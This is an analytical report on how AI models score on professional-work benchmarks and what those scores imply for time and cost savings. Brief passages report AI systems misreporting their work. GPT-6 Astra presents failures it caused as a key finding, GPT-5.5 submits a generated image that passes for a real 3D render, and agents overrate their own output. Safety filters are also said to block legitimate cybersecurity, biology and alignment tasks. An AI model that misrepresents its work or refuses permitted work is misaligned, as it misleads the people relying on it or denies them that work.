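Each occupation has five public tasks with nine comparisons on each, so its score is based on 45 comparisons and each task accounts for 20 percentage points. A model that won every comparison on four legal tasks and lost every one on the fifth would score 80%. Replacing the fifth task with one the model consistently won would raise its score to 100%.

The next table shows the 95% margin of error for a score of 83% in one occupation, using the same formula as for the overall score.

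| Correlation between comparisons on the same task | Margin with 5 tasks | Margin with 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 11 points | 4 points |
| 0.3 | 20 points | 8 points |
| 1 (always agree) | 33 points | 13 points |

The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, since adding its 33-point margin to 83% gives more than 100%. But even the smallest margin for five tasks is wide. Scores for nurse practitioners and registered nurses differed by 19 points in 2025, and the margin on that difference would be about 20 points if every comparison were independent.

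Chance could also explain much of the variation between occupations. If Claude's true rate were 48% in all 44 occupations and the correlation were 0.3, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 18% and the highest around 78%. The actual range on Nair's list is 17% to 81%. Some of the differences are surely real, but a ranking of jobs by these rates is mostly unreliable.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model scored low in some occupations. This isn't strong evidence that those occupations are hard for AI, because every model did the same five tasks in each occupation and was compared with the same five human deliverables. If the human work on those tasks was unusually good, every model would have scored low.

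OpenAI could publish more useful figures for GPT-5.4 by grading all 30 or more tasks in each occupation. Readers could then tell an occupation where the model scores 60% from one where it scores 90%, but they couldn't rank occupations a few points apart.

### Finance: building spreadsheets and answering questions

GPT-5.4's results on two finance tests point in opposite directions.

| Model | OpenAI's investment banking test | FinanceAgent v1.1 |
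|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 59.5% |

In the investment banking test, a model has to build the kind of spreadsheet that a junior analyst might make, such as an earnings forecast for a company. OpenAI created the test and reports an average score, so a model can apparently get partial credit for an incomplete spreadsheet. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs FinanceAgent, which tests financial research. A model has to find information in companies' public filings, interpret it and answer an analyst's question.

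A model can improve at one of these skills without improving at the other. OpenAI's focus on spreadsheets, for example, would raise the banking score but wouldn't help a model find the right figure in an annual report.

GPT-5.4 did beat GPT-5.2 on two other research tests. It scored 17 points higher on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and 68.1% against 63.1% on OfficeQA, which tests answering questions from documents. The decline on FinanceAgent may therefore be specific to financial questions or to the way OpenAI ran the test. It may also be chance. The decline was only 3.5 points, and even on a test with 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points if the two models' results were independent.

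The results suggest that GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.2 at making financial spreadsheets, but there is no evidence of a similar gain in financial research. A bank needs both skills, because a well-built valuation is still wrong if the model took last year's debt from the wrong line of a filing.

Other models soon did better on the research test. Claude Opus 4.7 led it in May with 64.4%, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 leads Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark at 64.4%* (Halberg, 2026).

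### Accounting and tax: tidy tasks and messy records

Two accounting tests published in October 2026 gave very different impressions of what AI can do. Neither includes GPT-5.4 in its main findings, but they help explain why a high score on well-specified tasks may not carry over to an accountant's whole job.

Mercor, which recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers as training data and tests, paid 12 licensed accountants to do four tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) calls them junior accountants, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience. Each task was part of a month-end close, when a company finalises its accounts for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and fill in a table.

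The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. GPT-4o had scored close to zero on the same tasks, and GPT-5 about 69%. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but dropped the idea because the models already got everything right on their own.

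The accountants' low average reflects the difficulty of the tasks as much as the accountants' ability. Mercor's experts had originally designed the tasks to make models fail, and filled them with easily overlooked requirements. One missed number could ruin several later answers. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company, both of which an accountant would normally have at month-end.

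Barton also reports that Claude cost $0.21 for each grading criterion it met, and the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of this gap is due to accuracy, because the accountants met only about 37% of the criteria. Their cost per criterion attempted was about $3.80, or about 18 times Claude's.

The perfect score applies to simplified tasks that Mercor took from a harder benchmark, APEX-Accounting. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.5% and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 61.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The same model can therefore seem flawless or unreliable depending on how much of the work the test includes.

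Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests tax work in which the records are messy and nobody points out all the problems. It has 50 assignments with a median of 30 files each. In one, a client that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in several of them. In another, the model has to reconcile a photograph of a handwritten receipt with spending records.

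In a third assignment, advice can be correct but inadequate. A client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date satisfies the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But she will stop meeting that requirement around the end of August 2027, so she needs to know that a long delay could be expensive. None of GPT-6 Astra's five answers mentioned the deadline, while all of Claude Opus's did.

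The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. To pass, a model has to meet at least 95% of an assignment's criteria, so it can fail even when most of its work is right. With 30 criteria and an independent 88% chance of meeting each one, a model would pass about 11% of the time. But a strict standard is reasonable for a tax return, where one overlooked source of income can lead to a penalty.

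Surge AI, like Mercor, sells training data and expert work to AI developers. A test that leading models fail is good advertising for that business because it suggests that developers need more expert-made material. Mercor could also benefit from Barton's argument that good tests now take many experts tens of hours to build, since it sells access to such experts. Its study's finding that models beat experts could still seem to work against its interests.

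The two results are compatible. Models have become excellent at finding and combining numbers when the instructions state exactly what to produce, but they are much less reliable when they have to decide what needs attention. GDPval's accounting tasks are closer to Mercor's because they come with clear prompts and the necessary files. A good score on them would not show that GPT-5.4 could take over a client's tax affairs.

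### Law: partial credit and strict pass marks

In the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI quoted a result of 91% on BigLaw Bench from Harvey, a customer that sells AI software to law firms. OpenAI's startup fund was an early investor in Harvey. Harvey built the test from the kinds of work that lawyers bill to clients, such as analysing a contract or drafting part of a document. A score is roughly the share of a lawyer-quality answer that the model produced, with deductions for mistakes.

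The 91% is therefore not the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 matched a lawyer, and it can't be compared with the 83.0% on GDPval. A model could score 91% by leaving out about a tenth of every answer. The omission might be harmless in a summary, but not if it's the clause that lets the other side cancel the contract. Harvey praised GPT-5.4's accuracy on long contracts and its analysis of complex transactions, but the quotation has no scores for other models, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-5.4 was.

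APEX-Agents, another Mercor benchmark, has a much stricter scoring rule. An automated judge checks each result against a list of criteria, and the model passes only if it meets all of them. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark with 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, with 160 tasks for each field. The tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces with shared files and office software. They include contract reviews and spreadsheet valuations, and most ask for a written answer rather than a finished document, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026).

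In January 2026, the best of the eight models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on its first attempt. GPT-5.2, which had scored 70.9% on GDPval a month earlier, came second, so it passed at most 24.0%. A model's work can be as good as a professional's and still miss an item on a checklist, and the professional's work might miss one too. The benchmark's headline score doesn't compare models with people, so the low pass rate isn't evidence that lawyers or bankers would have done better.

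OpenAI's announcement quoted Mercor as saying that GPT-5.4 topped the APEX-Agents leaderboard, but didn't give its score. By the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%, and GPT-5.4 had dropped out of the top five.

The rise from 24.0% to 75.5% in under a year probably reflects much better models, but the test has also changed. Mercor has released a revised version, and in July it added connections to financial data services, including the US government's database of company filings. The leaderboard also runs models at their maximum reasoning effort. For these reasons, *Is Bash All You Need?* warns against comparing its APEX-Agents results directly with the leaderboard's.

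These overall scores don't measure law alone, because two-thirds of the tasks come from banking and consulting. The legal tasks are all corporate, so a high score would be relevant to a firm that reviews contracts for acquisitions, but much less so to a lawyer who handles criminal defense or divorces.

### Healthcare: documents and patients

OpenAI's table of professional tests for GPT-5.4 has two on finance and none on healthcare. GDPval includes healthcare tasks, but they are a poor guide to clinical ability because three of the sector's five occupations are administrative: health services managers, supervisors of office staff and medical secretaries. A good result in that sector could mean that a model writes clear schedules and letters, which don't require medical judgement.

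The nursing tasks are closer to clinical work, but the result is also a document. A nurse with more than 18 years of experience told Patwardhan and colleagues that the healthcare tasks required "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting, so at least some of them seem to involve writing up what a doctor has said. A model can do that well without being able to make the doctor's decisions.

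The skin lesion task involves more judgement, but a nurse in a clinic can also ask how long the patient has had the lesion, feel whether it is raised and check the rest of the skin. A test based on images removes most of these advantages, so a model that matches a nurse working from images may still do worse than the same nurse with the patient in the room.

GDPval excludes personal information and proprietary software. This matters more in healthcare than in most other fields, because hospitals keep patients' personal records in proprietary systems. Contributors replaced any real details that had slipped into the tasks with fictional ones. This was necessary to protect patients, but it means the model works from a prepared case and doesn't have to search years of notes or notice that two medication lists conflict.

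GDPval's scoring is also badly suited to decisions about care. It counts every loss the same, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks to patients. A hospital would need to know how often a model makes dangerous mistakes, and how often its staff catch them before they cause harm.

Mercor's APEX-1 covers medicine as well as banking, law and consulting, and the top model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 75.6%. But each task is a single text question and answer, and the overall score combines all four fields, so APEX-1 is no better than GDPval as evidence about treating patients.

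A hospital could test GPT-5.4 on documents such as discharge letters by having clinicians check its drafts against the patients' records. To test its effect on care, researchers would have to compare clinicians who use the model with similar clinicians who don't, and measure missed diagnoses, medication errors and patients' health afterwards.

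## Does the result carry over to longer and less clearly specified work?

GDPval mostly tests work that a professional could finish in a day or so, with a prompt that states what to produce. Many real projects last for weeks, and the person doing them has to find out what the client wants. The best evidence about such work comes from OpenAI's experiments on older models and from three other tests, which mostly cover models newer than GPT-5.4.

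### What OpenAI found in 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the expert graders rated 89% of tasks in the gold subset well-specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. "Well-specified" meant that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would be in real work, so by this measure GDPval's prompts aren't unusually detailed. But the graders were rating finished instructions, and in an office somebody would first have to write them.

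Models do have to find some information themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) found in an Epoch AI report, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that over half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on web access. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the price list but has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet. Those standards are public, but a model can't search the web for something that only the client or a colleague knows.

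Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detailed prompts help by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human graders judged GPT-5's work worse with the shorter prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the tasks stayed the same and only the prompts changed. But the researchers don't describe giving the short prompts to a professional. If graders compared GPT-5's work with the original deliverables, GPT-5 had to guess at requirements the professionals had known. Another accountant or lawyer might also have done worse with less than half of the instructions. The researchers used an earlier version of the gold subset, so the results can't be compared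 with GDPval's published scores. GPT-5.4 may also cope better with short prompts than GPT-5 did.

The 2025 models' win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer. They were highest on tasks of up to two hours, which make up less than a quarter of the gold subset. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each hour of work right, it will get a two-hour task entirely right 90% of the time and a ten-hour task only 60% of the time. But professionals also make more mistakes on longer tasks, and the long tasks may come from different occupations than the short ones, so length may not be the cause.

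OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's results by task length, but its overall score limits how badly it can have done on the longer tasks. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less. If GPT-5.4 was tested on the gold tasks and all of its losses were on the longer half, it would still have won or tied 66% of the comparisons in that half. So even in the worst case, GPT-5.4 did reasonably well within the range of task lengths that GDPval covers.

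### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents, meaning models that work on their own with software tools, can complete paid freelance projects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects took 29 hours and cost the clients about $600 on average, but a few very long projects raise the average, as in GDPval. The medians are about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale AI. A typical RLI project therefore takes roughly twice as long as a typical GDPval gold task, although the average is roughly four times as long.

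RLI and GDPval also test very different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham point out that RLI's designers chose projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so most are multimedia work. In one project, the agent gets photographs of a set of earbuds and has to make a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the deliverables are usually Microsoft Office files.

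Human evaluators judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the freelancer's. If it is, the project counts as automated. RLI's standard is close to GDPval's "wins or ties", although GDPval counts comparisons rather than projects.

The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when RLI came out. In the next table, the results for the four newest models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the rest come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

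| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Neither source has a score for GPT-5.4. It came out between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it would probably have automated between 2.5% and 6.3% of the projects. If so, GPT-5.4 would have failed more than nine in ten of these freelance projects, even though it matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval's comparisons on office documents.

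Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision, because agents tended to overrate their own output. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model under the old and new conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the rise is due to the change. The change can hardly explain the rise from 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, since both models came out after it.

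One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why RLI still needs human evaluators. The project was to draw a floor plan and make photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the file.

When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its evaluators with an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. The Center had set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on older models, but the threshold didn't work for newer ones. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The gap in pass rates is another reason for caution about GDPval-AA, which also uses language models as judges.

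RLI's results also cast doubt on the idea that longer work is harder for AI. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often. The Center for AI Safety explains that current models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, but can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The evidence is thin for the weaker models, because GPT-5.5's 15 successes are too few to reveal a moderate trend. But Claude Fable 5's 38 successes were not mostly short projects, which they should have been if length were the main obstacle.

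### Epoch AI's own work

RLI's projects are long, but like GDPval's tasks they come with a clear brief and only the files the work requires. For its Automation Reports, Epoch AI tested six leading models in conditions closer to an employee's. It gave them 11 tasks based on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each got one attempt at each task and no help from people.

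Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it expects from its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. It gives no score for GPT-5.4. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

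One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This kind of mistake is worse than a missing section or an ugly chart because the report can look finished while its main conclusion is wrong. To catch it, a reader has to check the runs and ask why so many are blank.

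In a graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one for the same task. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning from examples. That fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 did worse with shorter prompts.

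The 65% average is a slightly low estimate of how much of Epoch's work the models can do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with a perfect score, and weighted all tasks equally, the average would have been about 68%.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a narrow sample. Epoch's staff study AI, so they may be better than most employers at spotting its mistakes, and their work includes more research design than an ordinary office job. But the test has an advantage over GDPval, because the people who set the standard would have to use the work themselves.

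Epoch has tested models this way since before GPT-5.4 came out. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks from his work, and they failed all three (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). In November, Epoch tried again with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees either, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

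### Harder tasks in fewer fields

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, launched GDPx in November 2026 as a rival to GDPval. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (here, AI research that could improve AI itself). Fourteen specialist companies supplied the tasks.

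On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models at launch, with 12.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. GPT-5.4 wasn't one of the 20. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place with 19.3% by 26 November.

SemiAnalysis rejects the method OpenAI used to choose GDPval's occupations. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the industries that profit most from the best models rather than the whole economy, so a test of those models should concentrate on those industries. It argues that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations brings in a lot of work for which an expensive model isn't worth the money. SemiAnalysis therefore left out government, real estate and insurance. It also considers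 GDPval out of date because OpenAI designed the tasks before AI agents were widely used.

This is a good argument for telling the best models apart, which GDPval's wins-or-ties score now does poorly, but a weak one for finding out how much ordinary office work AI can do. Property managers and social workers still have documents to write, whether or not AI companies will earn much from that work. An employer in a field that GDPx leaves out would learn more from GDPval, even though its tasks are easier.

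GDPx's scores are low partly because of its design. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write finance and cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so they evidently wanted tasks that models would usually fail. Almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law at launch. Some models also lose points because their safety filters block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in these fields.

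### Why 83%, 65%, 41% and 12% can all be true

The four percentages belong to different models, but that isn't why they differ. GPT-5.4, which has the highest score, is the oldest of the models involved. The gaps are just as wide when the same model takes several of the tests:

| Model | GDPval | Epoch's tasks | RLI | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | – | 2.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | 6.3% | – |
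| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65% | 20.8% | 9.6% |

The tests must therefore account for most of the spread. They count different things and hold models to different standards:

| Test | What the percentage counts | What the model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons won or tied | One professional's deliverable |
| Epoch's tasks | Rubric items met, averaged over tasks | What Epoch expects from an employee |
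| RLI | Projects judged at least as good | The freelancer's finished project |
| GDPx | Points earned on tasks, all or nothing in finance and law | The task's own pass mark |

The scoring rule alone can change a result substantially, and GDPval's rule is less strict than one that requires work to meet every item on a checklist. The leading models in Epoch's test met 65% of the rubric items, but none of their work was good enough to accept without changes, so a strict pass-or-fail rule would have given them 0%. Similarly, on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in June but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks (The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*).

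OpenAI's experiment with shorter prompts is good evidence that missing context lowers a model's results, at least for GPT-5. It is less clear how much this contributes to the gaps between the four tests. RLI supplies all the necessary information, as GDPval does, so missing context can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI. Context probably matters for Epoch's tasks, and for tests such as APEX-Agents and DAYJOB, in which models have to work through irrelevant files or messy records. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without the clutter.

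The evidence on length conflicts. The 2025 models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but agents did no worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). In February, Brand and Burnham attributed the low RLI scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to models' weakness in multimedia work. The later results favour the multimedia explanation.

The gap between GDPval and RLI scores probably comes mostly from the difference between office documents and multimedia projects, but this is conjecture. Nobody has had the same graders judge both kinds of work by the same rule. If they did and the gap remained, the kind of work would be the likely cause. If the gap shrank, RLI's evaluators may be harder to satisfy than OpenAI's.

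**Human baseline.** Human performance is the least tested of these differences. GDPx's leaderboard has no score for professionals, and a chip designer might also fail most of the chip design tasks. Experts can do badly on tasks designed to be hard for AI, as the accountants in Mercor's study did. A score of 12% could therefore be far below a professional's, or above it. RLI shares GDPval's weakness here, because the model has to match one person's work.

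## How much time and money could a model with this score save?

Patwardhan and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the time a professional saves by trying a model first. For GPT-5.4, it suggests they would save about three hours on a task that takes nearly seven. This estimate is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the working times needed to calculate it properly.

### OpenAI's claims about speed and cost

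In September 2025, OpenAI said that leading models could do GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that these numbers covered only the model's running time and the API bill. The GDPval paper reported that GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than experts.

In December, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had worked more than 11 times as fast as experts, at less than 1% of the cost. It said this suggested the model could help "when paired with human oversight". The GDPval passage in the GPT-5.4 announcement has no speed or cost figures.

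Experts took 404 minutes per task on average, which puts GPT-5 at about 4.5 minutes and GPT-5.2 at up to 37. GPT-5.2 probably took longer because it did more thinking and checking. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four OpenAI models in the paper, was also the fastest. It was 327 times faster than experts but lost to them most of the time.

### Trying once, then redoing the work

A professional who gets a draft from a model still has to read it, and has to do the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for this as:

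expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the professional spends reviewing the draft, H is the time the professional needs to do the whole task, and w is the chance that the draft is acceptable. The professional spends M + R on every task, plus H if the draft is unacceptable, which has a probability of 1 − w.

In the paper, R is 109 minutes and GPT-5's w is 0.39:

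4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Using GPT-5 cuts the time per task from 404 minutes to 360, a speed-up of 1.12. That saves about 44 minutes, although GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times faster than a person.

A model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H. For GPT-5, that threshold is 28%. GPT-4o's w was only 12.5%, so by this formula a professional who tried it first would have taken about 15% longer than one who worked without it.

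### What the formula gives for GPT-5.4

The table below applies the formula to newer models, using the 2025 values of H and R and an assumed time of 37 minutes for GPT-5.4, the same as GPT-5.2's.

| Model and what the professional accepts | w | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, paper's win rate | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2, clear wins only | 49.8% | 349 minutes | 1.16 |
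| GPT-5.2, wins or ties | 70.9% | 264 minutes | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.4, wins or ties | 83.0% | 215 minutes | 1.88 |
| A model whose drafts are always acceptable | 100% | 146 minutes | 2.77 |

For GPT-5.4, the saving is 189 minutes per task. The 12.1-point gain over GPT-5.2 is worth 49 of those minutes.

Even a model that never failed would be less than three times as fast as a professional, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. Lijo (2026) makes the same point about GPT-5 in *Counting the Bandages*, where the model's speed-up could not exceed 3.6 if a person reviewed every output. Once a model is mostly right, faster checking saves more time than further gains in its score. Cutting review from 109 minutes to 60 would raise GPT-5.4's speed-up to 2.44, a larger increase than it would get from winning or tying 90% of comparisons.

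The 37 minutes could be too high or too low. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 uses significantly fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) than GPT-5.2, but it ran GPT-5.4 at a higher effort setting. The professional can also do something else while the model runs. If only the professional's working time counts, M drops out of the calculation and the speed-up is 2.27.

Accepting ties is reasonable, since a tied draft is as good as the professional's. The AI Daily Brief's *GPT 5.4 First Test Results* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a win rate of 70.8% without ties, which matches the number in The Decoder's muddled caption. If that figure is correct, a professional who accepted only clear wins would get a speed-up of 1.53.

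A less demanding professional would save more than the table shows, because graders considered about 48% of GPT-5's losing drafts usable. If professionals had accepted those too, GPT-5's w would have been about 68% and its speed-up 1.67 instead of 1.12.

### The saving in money

The cost formula is the same, with dollars in place of minutes. The paper values the professional's work at $361 per task and the review at $86. GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task. GPT-5.2 cost just under 1% as much as the expert, which would be up to $3.61 per task.

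GPT-5.4 charges more per token than GPT-5.2, but the total bill depends on how many tokens it uses. According to *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, Artificial Analysis paid $2,951 to run its tests on GPT-5.4 and $2,304 on GPT-5.2, an increase of 28%. The same increase on GDPval would make GPT-5.4's cost about $4.60 per task:

$4.60 + $86 + 0.17 × $361 = $152

The $152 cost is about 42% of the professional's $361, a saving of $209. The model accounts for only 3% of that cost, and the rest is for people's time. A large cut in OpenAI's prices would therefore make little difference to an employer, and a much more expensive model could be worth buying if it reduced review time.

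### Trying again after a failure

Instead of redoing a bad draft, the professional can ask the model for another. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the expected time for up to n attempts, after which the professional does the task by hand:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The first part is the time spent on the attempts, and the second is the time spent doing the task by hand if they all fail. As n grows, the second part approaches zero and the expected time approaches (M + R) ÷ w. For GPT-5 this is 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39, as reported in the paper. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 176 minutes and a speed-up of 2.3.

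This calculation assumes that a model's chance of completing a task stays the same after it fails. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose GPT-5 had a 60% chance on half of the tasks and an 18% chance on the other half. Its average would still be 39%, but retrying until it succeeded would take about 410 minutes per task on average, slightly longer than doing every task by hand.

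In the extreme case, GPT-5.4 would always succeed on 83% of tasks and never on the other 17%. A second attempt at a failed task would then also fail, and the time spent on it would reduce the speed-up from 1.88 to 1.69. If the professional kept retrying without limit, they would never finish the other 17% of tasks.

The researchers argue that their formula understates the model's savings, because a professional can improve the prompt after seeing what went wrong and will review the second draft faster. Both effects are plausible, but which is stronger depends on why the first draft failed. A better prompt can fix a misunderstanding, but it won't give the model a skill it lacks.

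### "4 hours 38 minutes"

A more generous estimate circulated on the day GPT-5.4 came out. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results* (2026) reported that the model saved an average of 4 hours 38 minutes on a seven-hour task. The figure came from a post on X by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, not from OpenAI. Mollick had updated a chart from the GDPval paper by extrapolating from GPT-5.2 Pro. He used a success rate of 82%, which matches GPT-5.4 Pro's score rather than GPT-5.4's.

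Mollick reportedly allowed one hour for review. With a single attempt, that gives:

420 − 60 − 0.18 × 420 = 284 minutes, or 4 hours 44 minutes

Another six minutes for prompting and running the model would bring the saving down to 4 hours 38 minutes. But the paper's 109-minute review, with seven minutes of model time and unlimited attempts, gives the same saving, since (109 + 7) ÷ 0.82 is about 142 minutes. The chart he updated shows repeated attempts, and Blockchain.News mentions retries, so it isn't clear which calculation he used.

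The figure depends on a favourable assumption, either that a review takes about half as long as graders needed or that retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts. If the model makes one attempt that takes 37 minutes and the review takes 109 minutes, the saving on a seven-hour task is about 3 hours 18 minutes.

In January, Mollick had published a similar estimate in *Management as AI superpower*, on One Useful Thing. He estimated a saving of three hours, assuming a 72% success rate and an hour of evaluation. His later estimate was 98 minutes higher, but raising the success rate from 72% to 82% adds only 42 minutes on a seven-hour task. More than half of the apparent improvement must therefore have come from other changes in the calculation.

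### How much the assumptions matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time for GPT-5.4, starting from a speed-up of 1.88. The half-hour for the prompt and the faster repairs are invented values.

| Changed assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing the prompt takes the professional 30 minutes | 1.65 |
| Fixing a failed draft takes half as long as starting again | 2.24 |
| The professional's own work also needs a 109-minute review | 2.20 |

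**Task times.** The saving depends heavily on H, which is based on times the task writers reported. Snorkel AI's experts put the median for the same tasks at 2.34 hours, or 140 minutes. On a task of that length, 146 minutes of model and review time would leave no saving even if the draft were perfect. Shorter tasks should take less time to review, but the paper gives only an average review time for all tasks.

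The formula also multiplies an average failure rate by an average task time, which is accurate only if models fail equally often on short and long tasks. The 2025 models failed more often on long ones. In a hypothetical example, half of the tasks take two hours and the other half take about eleven and a half hours. GPT-5.4 fails on 7% of the short tasks and 27% of the long ones. Its overall failure rate is still 17%, but its speed-up falls to 1.66 because most of the failures are on tasks that take a long time to redo.

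**Wages.** Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages, but the unusually experienced people they recruited probably earn more. If everyone's pay were twice as high, the dollar saving would roughly double. The percentage saved would hardly change, because the reviewer's time would also cost twice as much.

The 109-minute review time comes from graders, who had to read two deliverables and choose the better one. An employee would usually read only one, which should be faster, but an employee responsible for the result may also need to trace figures back to their sources, which graders could skip. Nobody has measured how long a professional takes to approve one of these drafts for actual use.

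**Missed errors.** The formula assumes that reviewers reject every bad draft and accept every good one. Lijo argues that time saved means little unless it is reported with the extra errors that reviewers miss. In his mathematical model of checking, workers who judge an AI model's reliability correctly spend less time checking as it improves, and each halving of its error rate saves the same number of minutes. Workers who trust it too much save time at first but lose more later to the errors they missed.

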